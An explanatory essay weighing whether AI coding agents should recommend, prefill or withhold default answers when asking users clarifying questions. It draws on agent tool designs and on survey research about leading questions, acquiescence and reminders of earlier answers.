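# Should AI agents suggest a default answer when they ask for clarification?

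## What a default answer is when an agent asks a question

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in steps, such as opening files and running commands, and uses the results to choose its next step. The user's instruction is often only a sentence or two long, and it sometimes leaves open something that affects the work. The agent can then ask the user a clarifying question. It can also attach a default answer, which is any answer that the agent marks, fills in or will act on unless the user chooses otherwise.

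There are three main views on what the agent should do. One is that it should recommend an answer, which saves the user effort. Another is that it should ask a neutral question, with no answer marked as preferred, because people tend to go along with what a machine suggests. The third is that it should work from a stated assumption, acting on a guess without waiting for a reply and telling the user what it guessed. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigns users of an agent to recommended or neutral options, so the evidence comes mostly from related subjects, such as defaults in other kinds of choice, survey questions and AI suggestions outside clarification.

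### Why instructions leave things open

The problem is easiest to see in coding agents, because their makers publish the question formats and some of their users publish whole sessions. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers for *SWE-chat*. The agents made about 2 million tool calls in response to about 229,000 prompts, an average of close to nine per prompt. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or running a command. Many of these actions rest on a small decision that the prompt never mentioned.

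Requests have gaps partly because of how people write them. Baumann and colleagues sorted the sessions by the user's behaviour, and one type is the "vague requester", who underspecifies the task and leaves the decisions to the agent. Another type changes the goal midway. Careful users leave gaps too, because they may not have come across the question yet, or may know the answer so well that they don't think to write it down.

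Agents seldom ask about these gaps. In the same data, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or pushed back on about half of their prompts. Pushback includes plain reports that something failed, and developers who agree to publish their sessions are early adopters, so the second figure doesn't show that half the prompts needed a question. Still, an agent that asks so rarely has presumably settled many points by itself.

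### One question from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent to rename a data field in an order system from `cust_ref` to `customer_id`. The agent changes the name throughout the code, but the request doesn't say whether the system should keep accepting the old name for a while. The agent searches the code, finds nothing else that uses `cust_ref`, and decides to drop the old name because that is tidier. But the user knows that an outside customer's software still relies on the old name and would break without it. That software isn't in the code the agent searched, so more searching there wouldn't find it.

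In Claude Code, the agent asks a question by making a tool call. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the model writes the question and the possible answers and passes them to a tool named AskUserQuestion. The developer's application shows them to the user, and the agent pauses its work. The pause can last indefinitely, or the process can shut down and resume the saved session later. The user selects an option or types her own answer. The application then returns the text of each question paired with the label of the chosen option, and the agent continues.

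Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) describes two earlier designs. The first put the questions next to a finished plan, which confused the model because an answer could contradict the plan. The second had the model write its questions in a special text format, but the model kept adding sentences or dropping options. The tool that replaced both opens a window with the questions and blocks the agent until the user answers, so the user can supply the missing fact before anything breaks.

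Whether the user thinks of her customer may depend on the wording of the options, which the model controls. *Structured Input Showdown* (2026) compares the question tools in three coding products. A developer wrote twelve questions with exact text and long option descriptions, then had each agent put them to the user. Claude Code shortened the descriptions, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, often cut them to bare keywords. This was one developer's test with questions about a role-playing game, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary work. In the renaming case, the user might well think of her customer if she read "outside software that reads the old name will stop working", but probably not if she read only "Remove old name".

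### Six forms of default answer

A default answer can take several forms, which the table lists from weakest to strongest. A default is stronger when the user has to do less for the agent's answer to take effect.

| Form | In the renaming case | What the user does to accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Listed first | "Remove the old name" heads an unmarked list | Selects it |
| Recommended option | The same option carries the label "(Recommended)" | Selects it |
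| Prefilled answer | A field for the number of days to keep the old name already contains 0 | Leaves the number alone and confirms |
| Preselected option | The box for removal already has a tick in it | Confirms |
| One reply that accepts every default | Removal is one of several answers already on a form | Submits the form once |
| Adopted after a time limit | Removal goes ahead when a countdown ends | Nothing |

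This ranking is by user effort, which is separate from how much each form sways people. Some of the placements are debatable. Accepting a labeled answer takes no less effort than accepting one at the top of the list, but the label adds an explicit recommendation. Prefilled and preselected answers could switch places, since one keystroke accepts either. Even a neutral question with options has to list one answer first.

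Codex combines the two mildest forms. The tool description in Rao's *Feat: request user input tool* (2026), a January change to the Codex code, allows one to three questions at a time, preferably one. Each can have two or three mutually exclusive options, with a short sentence on the effect of choosing each. The model should put the recommended option first and add "(Recommended)" to its label. If a question is free-form, the model should give no options. The description doesn't provide for a list without a recommendation, so a model that follows it exactly will recommend an option even when it has little basis for choosing one.

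Claude Code's tool takes one to four questions with two to four options each, and Anthropic advises developers to add an "Other" choice for free text. That choice is useful in the renaming case because the user may want to keep the old name for this one customer only, an option the agent had no reason to list. Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, gained an experimental question tool at about the same time as Codex. This tool also accepts free text, and Visual Studio Code's *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026) describes its recommended answers as "highlighted for quick decisions".

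Prefilled and preselected answers are more typical of forms. The main standard here is the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI applications to outside programs, called servers, that supply tools and data. A server that needs something from the user can send a form through the application and include default values. At first, only yes-or-no fields could have defaults, according to the Model Context Protocol proposal to extend them. The protocol then added defaults for text, numbers and choices from a list (Model Context Protocol changelog, 2025).

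Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) sets out the protocol's current rules. An application that supports defaults should fill them in before the user sees the form. It must let the user review and change the answers before it sends them, and it must offer clear ways to decline or cancel. The specification defines "accept" to mean that the user explicitly approved and submitted the answers, so even a pre-filled default takes effect only after the user acts.

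A single press of Submit returns the whole form, so a user can accept a default without reading it. Suppose the renaming agent's form has four fields: the new name, the version number, whether to update the documentation and whether to remove the old name. A user who checks the first three and skims the fourth still accepts all four. The reply contains the values and the word "accept", but it doesn't show which values she typed and which she never looked at. The Model Context Protocol software development kit for TypeScript also has an optional extension, outside the protocol, that fills in defaults for fields the user leaves out.

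In this protocol the server asks the question rather than the agent, so the case is close to an agent's own question but not identical. Agents that use a separate standard, the Agent Client Protocol, have been able to ask their users for structured information through similar forms since July 2026, according to that protocol's *elicitation stabilized* (2026).

Some tools combine several forms of default. In *ask.rs*, a source file from the small open agent oxi, a single setting named `recommended` adds the label, sets where the cursor starts and supplies the answer if time runs out. A model that only means to give mild advice therefore also decides what happens if the user doesn't reply in time. The documentation page *ask* for oh-my-pi, another open agent, describes a time limit that is off unless the user turns it on. When time runs out, the program takes the recommended option or, if there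 is none, the first in the list. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions* (Mercer, 2026) reports that Codex questions can also have a time limit.

### Four biases and two probabilities

Suppose the user in the renaming case accepts removal even though she knows about the customer. Four biases could explain her choice, and distinguishing them is useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The default effect is how much making an option the default increases the share of people who choose it. If 30 of 100 users choose removal from a neutral list, and 45 of another 100 choose it when it is preselected, the default effect is 15 percentage points. The term describes this outcome regardless of users' reasons, and the other three biases may contribute to it.

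Anchoring is the tendency of a judgement, often a number, to shift towards a value seen beforehand. Suppose the agent asks how many days the old name should keep working, and the field already contains 30. A user who would have written 180 in an empty field writes 60. The default answer influenced her even though she rejected it, so counting accepted defaults would miss the effect.

Automation bias means relying on a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. The user reads that the agent searched the code and found no other use of the old name. She assumes the matter is settled and does not consider whether any customers she knows of use the name. This mistake is easy to make because the search result is true.

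Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement, or to answer yes to a question, whatever its content. A user who acquiesces says yes to "Shall I remove the old name?" and would also have said yes to "Shall I keep the old name working?" The usual way to detect acquiescence is to reverse the question. It has much less influence when the agent offers a list of options instead of a yes-or-no question, though the default effect and automation bias can still affect the answer.

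How much this matters depends on two probabilities. The hit rate, *q*, is the probability that the agent's default answer is what the user wants. The wrong-acceptance rate, *a*, is the probability that a user who wants something else accepts the default anyway. Here, "what the user wants" means the answer she would give after recalling what she knows. In the renaming case, she wants to keep the old name even if she clicks on removal, so that click counts towards *a*.

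The share of questions that end with a wrongly accepted default is then

(1 − *q*) × *a*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the hit rate is 0.9 and the wrong-acceptance rate *a* is 0.3. The default answer is then wrong for 10 users in 100, and 3 of them accept it. If the hit rate falls to 0.6 and *a* stays the same, the default is wrong for 40 users and 12 accept it. The suggestion doesn't necessarily cause all of these errors, because some users would pick the wrong option from an unmarked list too. A fair comparison is between *a* and the rate at which the same users would choose that option if it were unmarked.

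An agent can often raise *q* by searching more thoroughly before it asks. The wrong-acceptance rate, *a*, depends more on the user and the form of the question, but it may also rise with *q*, because users may well stop reading defaults closely if they are nearly always right. The errors that remain after a thorough search also tend to be of the renaming kind, where the agent can't inspect the deciding fact and the user's answer is the last chance to learn it.

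## The case for recommending an answer

The people who build these tools worry that users will find questions too much trouble to answer. That could be a reason for the agent to suggest an answer even in the renaming case, where doing so may seem odd because the user knows about the outside customer and the agent doesn't.

### Toolmakers' reasons

Anthropic built Claude Code's question tool to make the agent's questions easier to answer. The agent could already ask in plain text, but answering seemed to take "an unnecessary amount of time". Anthropic gives no timings, and it argues for a list of options without mentioning a recommendation.

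Other companies describe their question tools in similar terms. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* presents its tool as an alternative to guessing what the user meant. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent uses its tool to ask follow-up questions and confirm assumptions (GitHub, 2026). Multiple-choice questions can also help the agent's software, apart from saving the user effort. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that early versions of one agent wrote free-text questions, which its software struggled to parse. Its developers switched to multiple choice and added an "Other" field to every question.

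The security firm Trail of Bits offers *Ask Questions If Underspecified*, a set of instructions that users can install in Claude Code. Under these instructions, the agent should begin with one to five questions, preferably ones that rule out whole branches of work. Where appropriate, it should suggest a reasonable default for each and mark it clearly. The user can reply `1b 2a 3c` to pick individual answers, or type `defaults` to accept every recommended choice. Some questions also offer "Not sure - use default". After the user replies, the agent restates the choices in plain language. It may explore the project but may not edit files until it has the essential answers.

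OpenAI's planning instructions for Codex, as they appear in a copy of the code on another site, separate facts the agent can discover from preferences. The agent must run at least two targeted searches before asking about a fact. It should ask about preferences early, offer two to four mutually exclusive options and recommend the one that matches the user's apparent goals. In a sample question about which priority should guide the work, the recommended answer is "Ship fast". A later version from OpenAI keeps the recommended default.

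OpenAI also wants Codex to ask about important trade-offs even when it could have assumed an answer. Coding agents seldom ask at present. If a recommendation makes each question easy to answer, they can ask about more of the decisions they now make by themselves, which is a better argument for recommendations than saving a few seconds.

### Choosing takes less effort than composing

The Australian software consultancy SSW tells developers to have their assistants offer a table of options and ask for a single letter in reply. In SSW's words, "the AI does the thinking upfront". *The Keyhole Effect* (2026) gives the usual psychological explanation, that people recognise things more easily than they recall them.

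In the renaming case, the agent might ask an open question, such as "What should happen to the old name?" The user then has to think of the possibilities and describe the one she wants. If the agent lists "Accept both names for 90 days" as an option, she can choose an arrangement she might not have thought of.

Experiments give this argument some support. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), 388 people conveyed their preferences to GPT-4 about online articles, the ethics of stealing bread and the rules for a valid email address. Each person used one of several methods. Some answered yes-or-no questions, some answered open-ended ones, and others wrote a paragraph without being asked any questions. People generally found answering questions, especially yes-or-no ones, less mentally demanding than writing the paragraph. The yes-or-no questions also helped GPT-4 predict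 people's later judgements better than the paragraph did in all three subjects, though the result for stealing bread was statistically uncertain.

One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted one that ended in .edu. The concrete case revealed something the written rule had left out. A good list of options might do the same for the renaming user.

It is less clear that a list saves thinking time. In *Contextual Response Interpretation for Automated Structured Interviews*, Sahijwani, Dhole and colleagues (2023) gave 139 people a questionnaire about skin and hair care. They first typed their answers in a chat, then answered the same questions from lists. On the twelve questions the researchers analysed, people waited about 11 seconds before their first keypress or click in both formats. Typing the answer then took much longer than clicking. The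 list seems to have saved people typing time but not thinking time, even though they had already answered each question once and could see what they had typed.

The lists also lost information. When other people tried to match a sample of the typed answers to the listed options, 26% of the answers fitted none of the options. For a question about the participant's natural hair, 64% fitted none. An agent's list could lose information in the same way if it had no free-text choice.

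In *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours*, Paludan, Fredsgård and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people to play clients preparing to meet a graphic designer. Some answered in free text, and others mostly chose from options, with free text available if nothing fitted. Ratings of efficiency didn't differ significantly between the two formats, and people rated the choice-based versions about half a point less dependable. One participant found the options "a bit too closed and mechanical" when they didn't fit. But when an AI ran the conversation, choosing from its options produced clearer answers than free text, so a list may help the person reading the answers more than the person giving them.

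### Clickable answers in web search

Web search has by far the most data on clarifying questions. Bing sometimes shows a question above its results, with up to five clickable answers. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (Zamani, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) studied 74.6 million displays of these questions. It counted a search as unsatisfying if the user quickly left a result or soon reworded the query. Dissatisfaction was 16.6% lower in sessions where people used the clarifying question than in Bing searches overall. The paper warns that the comparison isn't fully representative, since Bing shows no question for many queries. People who click on an answer may also differ from those who ignore it.

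The number of options seems to matter a little. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) reports that people were more satisfied with three to five options than with two, probably because two rarely cover everything a searcher might want.

People may also be more patient with questions than toolmakers fear. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) found that participants in an online shopping experiment were willing to answer 11 to 21 questions on average. A developer who has handed a task to an agent may have less patience than someone looking for a product. Between 12% and 17% of the participants' answers contradicted the description of the product they were looking for, so even willing users can give wrong answers.

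Satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether a question led to the right result. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions, each with two options and no default. It gave a benefit and a drawback for each option. This group was more satisfied (5.3 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and reported that answering took little effort.

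The researchers had also planted errors in some of the recommendations, such as a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it within one. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. The recommendations they received also reflected their stated preferences, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, the questions made people less careful even though they didn't recommend anything. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) describes a milder version of the problem. Participants felt that a series of either-or questions had covered their preferences well, but many thought less of the questions after seeing the cases that the model had to judge.

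### What the label adds to a list

All of this evidence concerns the effect of listing options or of asking the user at all. None of these experiments compared a list that marks a default with the same list unmarked. The main objection to recommending an answer is that a neutral question can save the user most of the same time. SSW's table has two to four options, each with a short rationale and none marked as preferred. In the renaming case, the user could reply "B" to such a table as quickly as she could accept a recommendation.

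Even a neutral list has to put one answer first, but the order had only a modest effect on clicks in Bing's data. Zamani and colleagues compared versions of the same question in which two neighbouring answers had swapped places. When there were two answers, an answer drew a higher share of clicks on the left than on the right in about 56% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no effect. With four or five answers, the first place had no advantage over the second.

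With the Trail of Bits reply codes, typing `defaults` takes eight keystrokes, the same as typing `1b 2a 3c`, so any extra saving must come from not having to compare the options, or even read them. This helps when nearly everyone wants the same answer. When Bing asked which version of Windows people were looking for, Windows 10 drew more than ten times as many clicks as the other versions. A developer facing five such questions would probably be glad to accept the defaults.

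In the renaming case, however, comparing the options might remind the user of her customer. Trail of Bits includes a very similar sample question about which versions the work should be compatible with. Its default is "Current project defaults", and the alternative is to support older versions too. If the renaming agent used that template, a user who typed `defaults` would probably drop the old name and break her customer's software.

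Suggestions also don't always save time. In an experiment covered later, AI-suggested labels didn't make people faster. Researchers have hardly measured the time saved with coding agents. *CONTRA* (2026), which presents a method for choosing which questions a coding agent should ask, leaves the effect on developers' effort to future work.

### When the agent knows more

The objection is weaker when the user can't judge the options herself. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help people form preferences as well as ask about them, because people often don't know enough to have a preference yet. In one simulated conversation, a shopper wants an A-line dress and the agent immediately asks six questions. One is about fabric, and she needs an explanation before she can answer. The agent ends the conversation without showing her any dresses.

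Something similar could happen later in the renaming case, if the user has remembered her customer and wants both names to work. The agent could accept either name throughout the code, convert the old name when an order arrives, or create a second version of the interface. It has just read the code and may have good reasons to prefer the conversion. If it lists all three options neutrally, a user who has never maintained such an interface will probably have to send another message asking which one it would choose. People often read a default as advice anyway, so it is clearer to recommend an option openly and give the reason.

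The agent has no such advantage in judging whether anyone outside still uses the old name. "Not sure - use default" is a sensible answer to the technical question but a risky one here, because if the default were to remove the old name, the agent would treat the user's doubt as permission to remove it. A user who isn't sure whether outside software needs the old name should find out, or keep the name working in the meantime.

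OpenAI's division into facts and preferences doesn't fit this question well either. The customer's dependence on the old name is a fact, but Codex can't discover it by searching the code. OpenAI lists backward compatibility as a preference that Codex shouldn't silently assume when it is unclear and important, so Codex should at least ask. It should then recommend whatever matches the user's apparent goals. A user who asks for a plain rename appears to want the old name gone, so Codex could follow its instructions and still recommend the wrong answer.

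An agent can also share much of what it knows in a neutral question. It could add a note to the option to remove the old name, such as "less code to maintain, but breaks any software that still sends the old name". The user would miss only the agent's opinion on which option is best overall. She probably doesn't need that opinion when she understands the consequences, as she does here, but she may need it when she is choosing between three ways of converting a data field.

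### Seeing what the agent believes

The agent usually has a guess whether or not it reveals one, and recommending an answer also lets the user see that guess and correct it. This works better when the agent includes its reason. If the option reads "Remove the old name (Recommended): nothing else in this code uses it", the user can see that the agent looked only at the code, and she may reply that a customer's software uses the name too. Without the reason, the label would show her what the agent prefers but not what it missed.

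*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta et al., 2026) tested a spreadsheet agent that shows users its guesses. The agent asked clarifying questions in a chat and then wrote a plan of up to seven steps. If the user skipped a question that the agent needed answered, the agent made an assumption and showed it in the plan. The user could edit the plan before the agent started work. In the paper's illustration, a woman building a household budget sees a category for debt payments that she doesn't need and deletes it.

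Twenty-four people tried this planning agent and a version that started work immediately. They preferred the planning agent and asked it for fewer changes afterwards, but the finished spreadsheets were about equally good. The planning agent combined questions, an editable plan and a button for running only some of the steps, so the experiment can't show how much the visible guesses contributed.

The agent could also reveal its belief without recommending an answer. It could write, "I found nothing else in this code that uses the old name. Does any outside software still need it?" The user sees the same gap in the agent's knowledge, and the agent asks her for the one fact that she has and it lacks.

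## The case for asking without suggesting an answer

The renaming agent asks its question because the user may know something it doesn't. If she accepts a recommended answer without thinking about it, the agent learns nothing but now has what looks like her approval, so it will probably stop looking for reasons to keep the old name. People who favour neutral questions think a suggested answer makes this kind of unthinking acceptance too likely.

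Another objection is that suggesting an answer may weaken the user's autonomy. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how far AI assistants support human agency, defined as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately. Asking clarifying questions is one of the six behaviours it scores. In the tests of this behaviour, a simulated user leaves out something crucial, and the assistant loses 4 of 10 points if its questions miss the most important gap. Another part of the benchmark covers major life decisions, where the worry is that the choice will come from the assistant instead of the user. Sturgeon and colleagues concede that experienced users may know their request is ambiguous and still prefer an immediate answer based on assumptions.

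Tests with simulated users can't show whether a suggestion changes a real person's answer. Survey researchers have studied this for decades because suggestions could skew their results.

### Leading questions

Survey manuals generally tell interviewers not to hint at the answer they expect. Interviewers do it anyway, often while trying to help. In *Suggestive Interviewer Behaviour in Surveys*, Smit, Dijkstra and van der Zouwen (1997) examined 654 exchanges and found that interviewers had offered answers suggestively in more than a quarter of them, especially after something had gone wrong. In one example, an interviewer asked how satisfied someone was with their income, and the person said it wasn't easy but they weren't complaining. The interviewer then offered only "dissatisfied" and "very dissatisfied", and the person chose "dissatisfied". The scale had a middle answer that sounds closer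 to what the person meant, but the interviewer never read it out.

An agent that turns a vague request into two options could make the same mistake. Smit and colleagues tested how much difference this mistake makes in an experiment with 235 people aged 55 and over in a small Dutch town. Interviewers asked whether they had needed to adapt to getting older, waited for a first reaction, and then offered answers from a five-point scale from "very often" to "never". Some interviewers offered three neighbouring answers that fitted the reaction. Others offered only "often" or only "not often", depending on whether the person leaned towards yes or no.

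When people heard three answers, 19% said "often", 46% said "now and then" and 6% said "not often". When they heard one, 33% said "often", 19% said "now and then" and 25% said "not often".

Another group of interviewers offered a single answer, but chose the one they thought best fitted the person's reaction. This is closer to what a recommending agent does, since it has read the project and makes an informed guess. Their results were more like those of the neutral interviewers, with 20% at "often", 17% at "not often" and 37% at "now and then". A suggestion seems to do less harm when the person making it has listened first.

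Only ten interviewers took part, and each used the same approach throughout, so differences between them may explain some of the gap. The people who heard a single answer also had to think of the others unaided, whereas an agent usually shows its recommended option next to the alternatives. The older research that Smit and colleagues review is mixed. In a 1965 experiment, leading questions caused no more distortion than neutral ones, and a 1970 experiment suggested that leading questions can help people admit to controversial behaviour.

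When asking people to explain their answers, some interviewers also introduced a topic themselves. After being asked about contact with family and friends, people rated the influence of ageing on those contacts at a median of 50 out of 100, compared with 15 after a neutral request to say more. When the topic was money, the median was 10 either way.

A question can be leading even if it marks no answer as the default. Loftus (1975) showed films of car accidents and other fast-moving events to 490 people in four experiments, then asked questions that sometimes presupposed an object that wasn't in the film. People asked such a question were more likely to say later that they had seen the object. Clifford and Sullivan, in *Do Survey Questions Spread Conspiracy Beliefs*, similarly report that people who had answered a standard survey question about a conspiracy theory were more likely to endorse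 that theory a week later.

Both findings concern beliefs about facts, so they are only indirect evidence about decisions in a software project. But the wording problem applies there too. Suppose the renaming agent asks, "How many days should the old name keep working before I remove it?" and leaves the field empty. The agent suggests no default answer, but its wording implies that the old name will be removed. A user who hasn't yet thought of her customer will probably type a number rather than question the removal.

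### Saying yes and taking the first option

Jon Krosnick, a psychologist who studies surveys, attributes many effects of question wording to what he calls satisficing. When a good answer would take a lot of thought, some people give one that merely seems acceptable. They may agree with whatever statement they are given, or pick the first reasonable option on a list. According to the theory, this is more likely when the question is hard and when the person has little ability or motivation to answer it well. A developer who has gone off to do other work while the agent runs may have little motivation to answer its question well.

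The best evidence on acquiescence comes from Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*. In six surveys in the United States and China, they asked 53 questions about political facts and rumours. For each question, people saw at random either the original statement, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", or its opposite. If people answered purely on content, estimated belief in the original claim would be the same with both versions, but it was higher with the original version for 52 of the 53 questions.

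The gap was sometimes very large. One question asked whether the director of the FBI had told Congress about newly found emails in October 2016. When the statement said that he had, 64% agreed. When it said that he had not, only 22% disagreed. Hill and Roberts propose a simple correction for this. If acquiescence adds as much to one version as it takes from the other, the real level of belief is the average,

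(64 + 22) / 2 = 43%,

and acquiescence accounts for 21 points in each direction. They warn that the assumption of equal effects is untested. Paying people for correct answers didn't seem to remove the problem.

A company that makes an agent could measure acquiescence in the same way, by reversing a question for some of its users. A single user wouldn't tolerate being asked both versions, but the agent can ask her "Should I remove the old name or keep it working?", so that a tendency to say yes doesn't favor either choice.

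For some questions the two versions gave almost the same result. The gaps were generally larger in the Chinese surveys, which Hill and Roberts suggest is because many of the statements were about American politics and would have been unfamiliar to respondents. If that is right, people are more likely to say yes when they know little about the subject. A developer who approves an agent's choice of an unfamiliar library may be doing so only because she can't think of an objection.

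A list of options largely avoids yes-saying, but its order can matter. *The Impact of Scale Direction on Data Quality* (2025) says that people usually favour the early options in an unordered list when they read it and the late ones when they hear it. The advice to put the recommended option first may therefore boost that option less in a voice assistant than on a screen. The boost may be small anyway, as it was in the Bing data. Shuffling the options would stop the order from favouring one answer across many users, but the order would still affect each user.

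### Reminding people of an earlier answer

The closest thing in survey research to a default answer is dependent interviewing, which is used in some surveys that question the same people every few months or years. In one version, the interviewer reads out what the person said last time and then asks about the present, for example "Last time you were working as a pharmacist. Is that still the case?" The suggested answer is probably right, and accepting it takes the least effort.

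An agent with a memory could ask almost exactly this kind of question, such as "In your last project you dropped old field names immediately. Shall I do the same here?" The comparison is looser when the agent guesses about something the user has never decided.

Researchers adopted these reminders because asking afresh makes the data show changes that never happened. For example, someone who has held the same job for two years may describe it differently in each interview, which is then recorded as a change of occupation. Jäckle and Eckman (2016), in *Is that still the same?*, tested reminders in a German telephone survey of 1,325 people, who gave two interviews a year apart. They randomly assigned people to one of five wordings. Four began with a reminder, and all four produced fewer reports of change than the fifth, which had no reminder.

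Fewer reported changes could mean that people answered more accurately, or that they left out real changes because it was easier to say yes. Jäckle and Eckman therefore compared the answers with government records of jobs and benefits. When the records showed that a job or benefit had continued from one year to the next, people reported this correctly more often if the interviewer had reminded them and asked "Is that still the case?" or "Has that changed?" Overall, though, the survey answers matched the records on change in roughly 85% of cases, with no significant difference between wordings.

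They also looked for signs of satisficing. If people were saying yes to save effort, the two wordings should have shifted answers in opposite directions, especially among people with weaker memories or less patience for thinking. They didn't find this pattern, and they recommend "Is that still the case?" In two British surveys, people did report more changes when interviewers asked "Has that changed?", but some then described the same situation as before.

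Reminders can also help people report things they would otherwise leave out. *The Impact of Dependent Interviewing on Measurement Error* describes a randomised British experiment that asked people about their sources of income and again checked the answers against government records. Reminders reduced under-reporting. This is similar to the argument that a list of options helps users recognise a possibility they wouldn't have thought of.

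Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, stopped reminding people of their earlier answers in its labour force survey in 2010 because the questionnaire had become too complicated. Pankowska, Bakker and colleagues (2021), in *Dependent Interviewing*, compared answers from before and after the change, using employers' records and a statistical model that allowed for mistakes in both sources. With a reminder, the odds that someone on a temporary contract would wrongly report a permanent one were about half as high. The researchers found no sign that reminders made people repeat old mistakes or miss real changes.

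That second result is weaker than it looks. Without a reminder, someone who had misreported their contract already had a more than 99% chance of making the same mistake three months later if nothing had changed, so reminders could hardly have made that mistake more common. The estimates for missed changes were also very imprecise. The wording of the questions may have mattered too. The old question was "Last time you had a temporary contract. Is this still the case?" and the new one was "Do you currently have a permanent contract?" A person who tends to say yes would report a temporary contract under the old wording and a permanent one under the new. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from a tendency to say yes that happened to favour the right answer.

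### When the reminder is false

A data-processing mistake once gave people a wrong reminder, which none of these experiments did deliberately. In a German survey about welfare, interviewers told 393 households that they had been receiving unemployment benefit at the time of the last interview, although the households had said in that interview that the benefit had ended. About 70% did not correct the false statement (Eggs and Jäckle, 2015, *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding*).

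Some people were right to accept the reminder. Eggs and Jäckle could match 354 of the households to government records, which showed that 74 had been receiving the benefit and had answered wrongly the first time. The reminder was false for the other 280, and 64% of them accepted it, so the wrong-acceptance rate *a* in the earlier formula was about 0.64. People could partly tell true reminders from false ones, since 92% of those who received a true one accepted it.

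The wording made it hard to object. The interviewer stated the reminder and then asked until when the benefit had continued, without asking whether the reminder was correct, so anyone who disagreed had to interrupt to say so. A user who sees a recommended option in a list can disagree more easily by choosing another option. The German case is more like an agent's message that opens with "As you're dropping the old name" and then asks about the date.

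People were more likely to accept the false reminder when the facts were harder to remember. Among households with two or more periods on the benefit around the time of the earlier interview, 84% let the reminder stand, compared with 60% of the others. The share was 80% when the benefit had ended one to three months before that interview, and 48% when it had ended at least 14 months before. The data don't support the explanation that people couldn't be bothered to object, since those who rounded most of their figures, gave the same answer to every item in a series, or seemed bored to the interviewer were no more likely to accept the reminder.

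Most of these people were probably unsure of the dates and trusted the interviewer's record, which the interviewer presented as their own earlier answer. If so, telling them to pay attention wouldn't have helped much. The renaming user, though, would know that the default was wrong if she thought of her customer, so a prompt about outside software could be enough for her.

Most people accepted the false reminder about the past but still reported correctly whether the household was receiving the benefit now, which was what the researchers most wanted to know. Of those who let the reminder stand, 12% got this wrong, against 1% of those who corrected it. A wrong default about a side issue may also do little damage to the rest of an agent's work, but in the renaming case the default is the decision itself.

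Eggs and Jäckle also describe an earlier accident in an American survey of young people, in which 610 people heard a reminder about welfare that contradicted what they had last said. Only a third corrected it. Nobody had records to check the answers against, so some of those who accepted the reminder may have been right. People who scored higher on an intelligence measure were more likely to correct the reminder.

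The good and bad results are compatible. Reminders work in ordinary surveys because most people's circumstances haven't changed, so most reminders are true. Suppose that 5 reminders in 100 are false and that people let 64% of those stand. About 3 people in 100 then end up with a false answer, and asking everyone afresh could easily cause more errors than that. If 50 reminders in 100 were false, 32 people would end up with a false answer. A survey's reminders are likely to be true because they repeat what the person said last time. An agent that has never asked the user about outside software has no such basis for its default. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) applies similar ideas from the checking of survey data to AI-suggested labels, which a later section covers.

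In some countries the tax authority sends people a tax return already filled in with the wages and bank interest that others have reported, and they only need to correct it. If the form leaves out some income and the taxpayer doesn't add it, it's hard to tell whether she noticed, since she saves money by keeping quiet. Failing to add a missing deduction is better evidence of inattention, because it costs her money. Similarly, if an agent's default is to skip the documentation, a user may accept it because it gets the work finished sooner, so her acceptance is weak evidence that she checked it.

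### Answers in the user's own words

A neutral list can still leave out what the user wants, as the lists in the questionnaire on skin and hair care often did. An open question avoids this problem. The user who asked for the renaming might answer that one customer still needs the old name until spring. That answer combines a fact with a preference, and the agent could hardly have listed it.

Open questions can also help people discover what they think. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, GPT-4 based each new question on the person's earlier answers, and participants said this raised considerations they hadn't thought of. Because the model writes the questions as it goes, the agent's developer doesn't have to foresee the right ones, and users can explain what they want gradually.

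However, that experiment doesn't show that open questions are always best. Its yes-or-no questions also did well, even though that kind is the most exposed to acquiescence. Many of them presented a concrete case, and asking whether a particular email address is valid can be productive without suggesting an answer.

A series of closed questions can seem more complete than it is, as many participants in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* found, so it may still help to end with an open question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" This would give people a chance to add what the earlier questions missed, although someone who believes those questions covered everything may not have much to say.

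How open the question should be depends on what the user is likely to remember. If the agent asks "What should happen to the old name?", she could easily answer "just delete it" without being prompted to think about who uses it. "Who or what outside this code still uses the old name?" is also open, but it directs her attention to where the problem is. It slightly suggests that something does use the name, and "Does anything outside this code use the old name, or not?" would be more neutral. The suggestion is probably harmless here, because a user who wrongly suspects that a customer needs the old name can check, but she can't check a possibility she never thinks of.

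### The same recommendation for many users

The harms described so far affect one user at a time. A widely used model advises a very large number of people, so if it habitually recommends the same thing, their choices could converge.

Suppose 1,000 teams each need a software library, four libraries are equally good, and one of them turns out to have a serious security flaw. If the teams spread themselves evenly, the flaw affects 250 of them. Now suppose a model recommends the same library to everyone and 900 teams accept, while the rest divide evenly among the others. The flaw then has a one-in-four chance of affecting 900 teams and a three-in-four chance of affecting about 33. The average is still 250, and no single team runs a greater risk than before, but in the worst case the flaw now affects 900 teams at once instead of 250.

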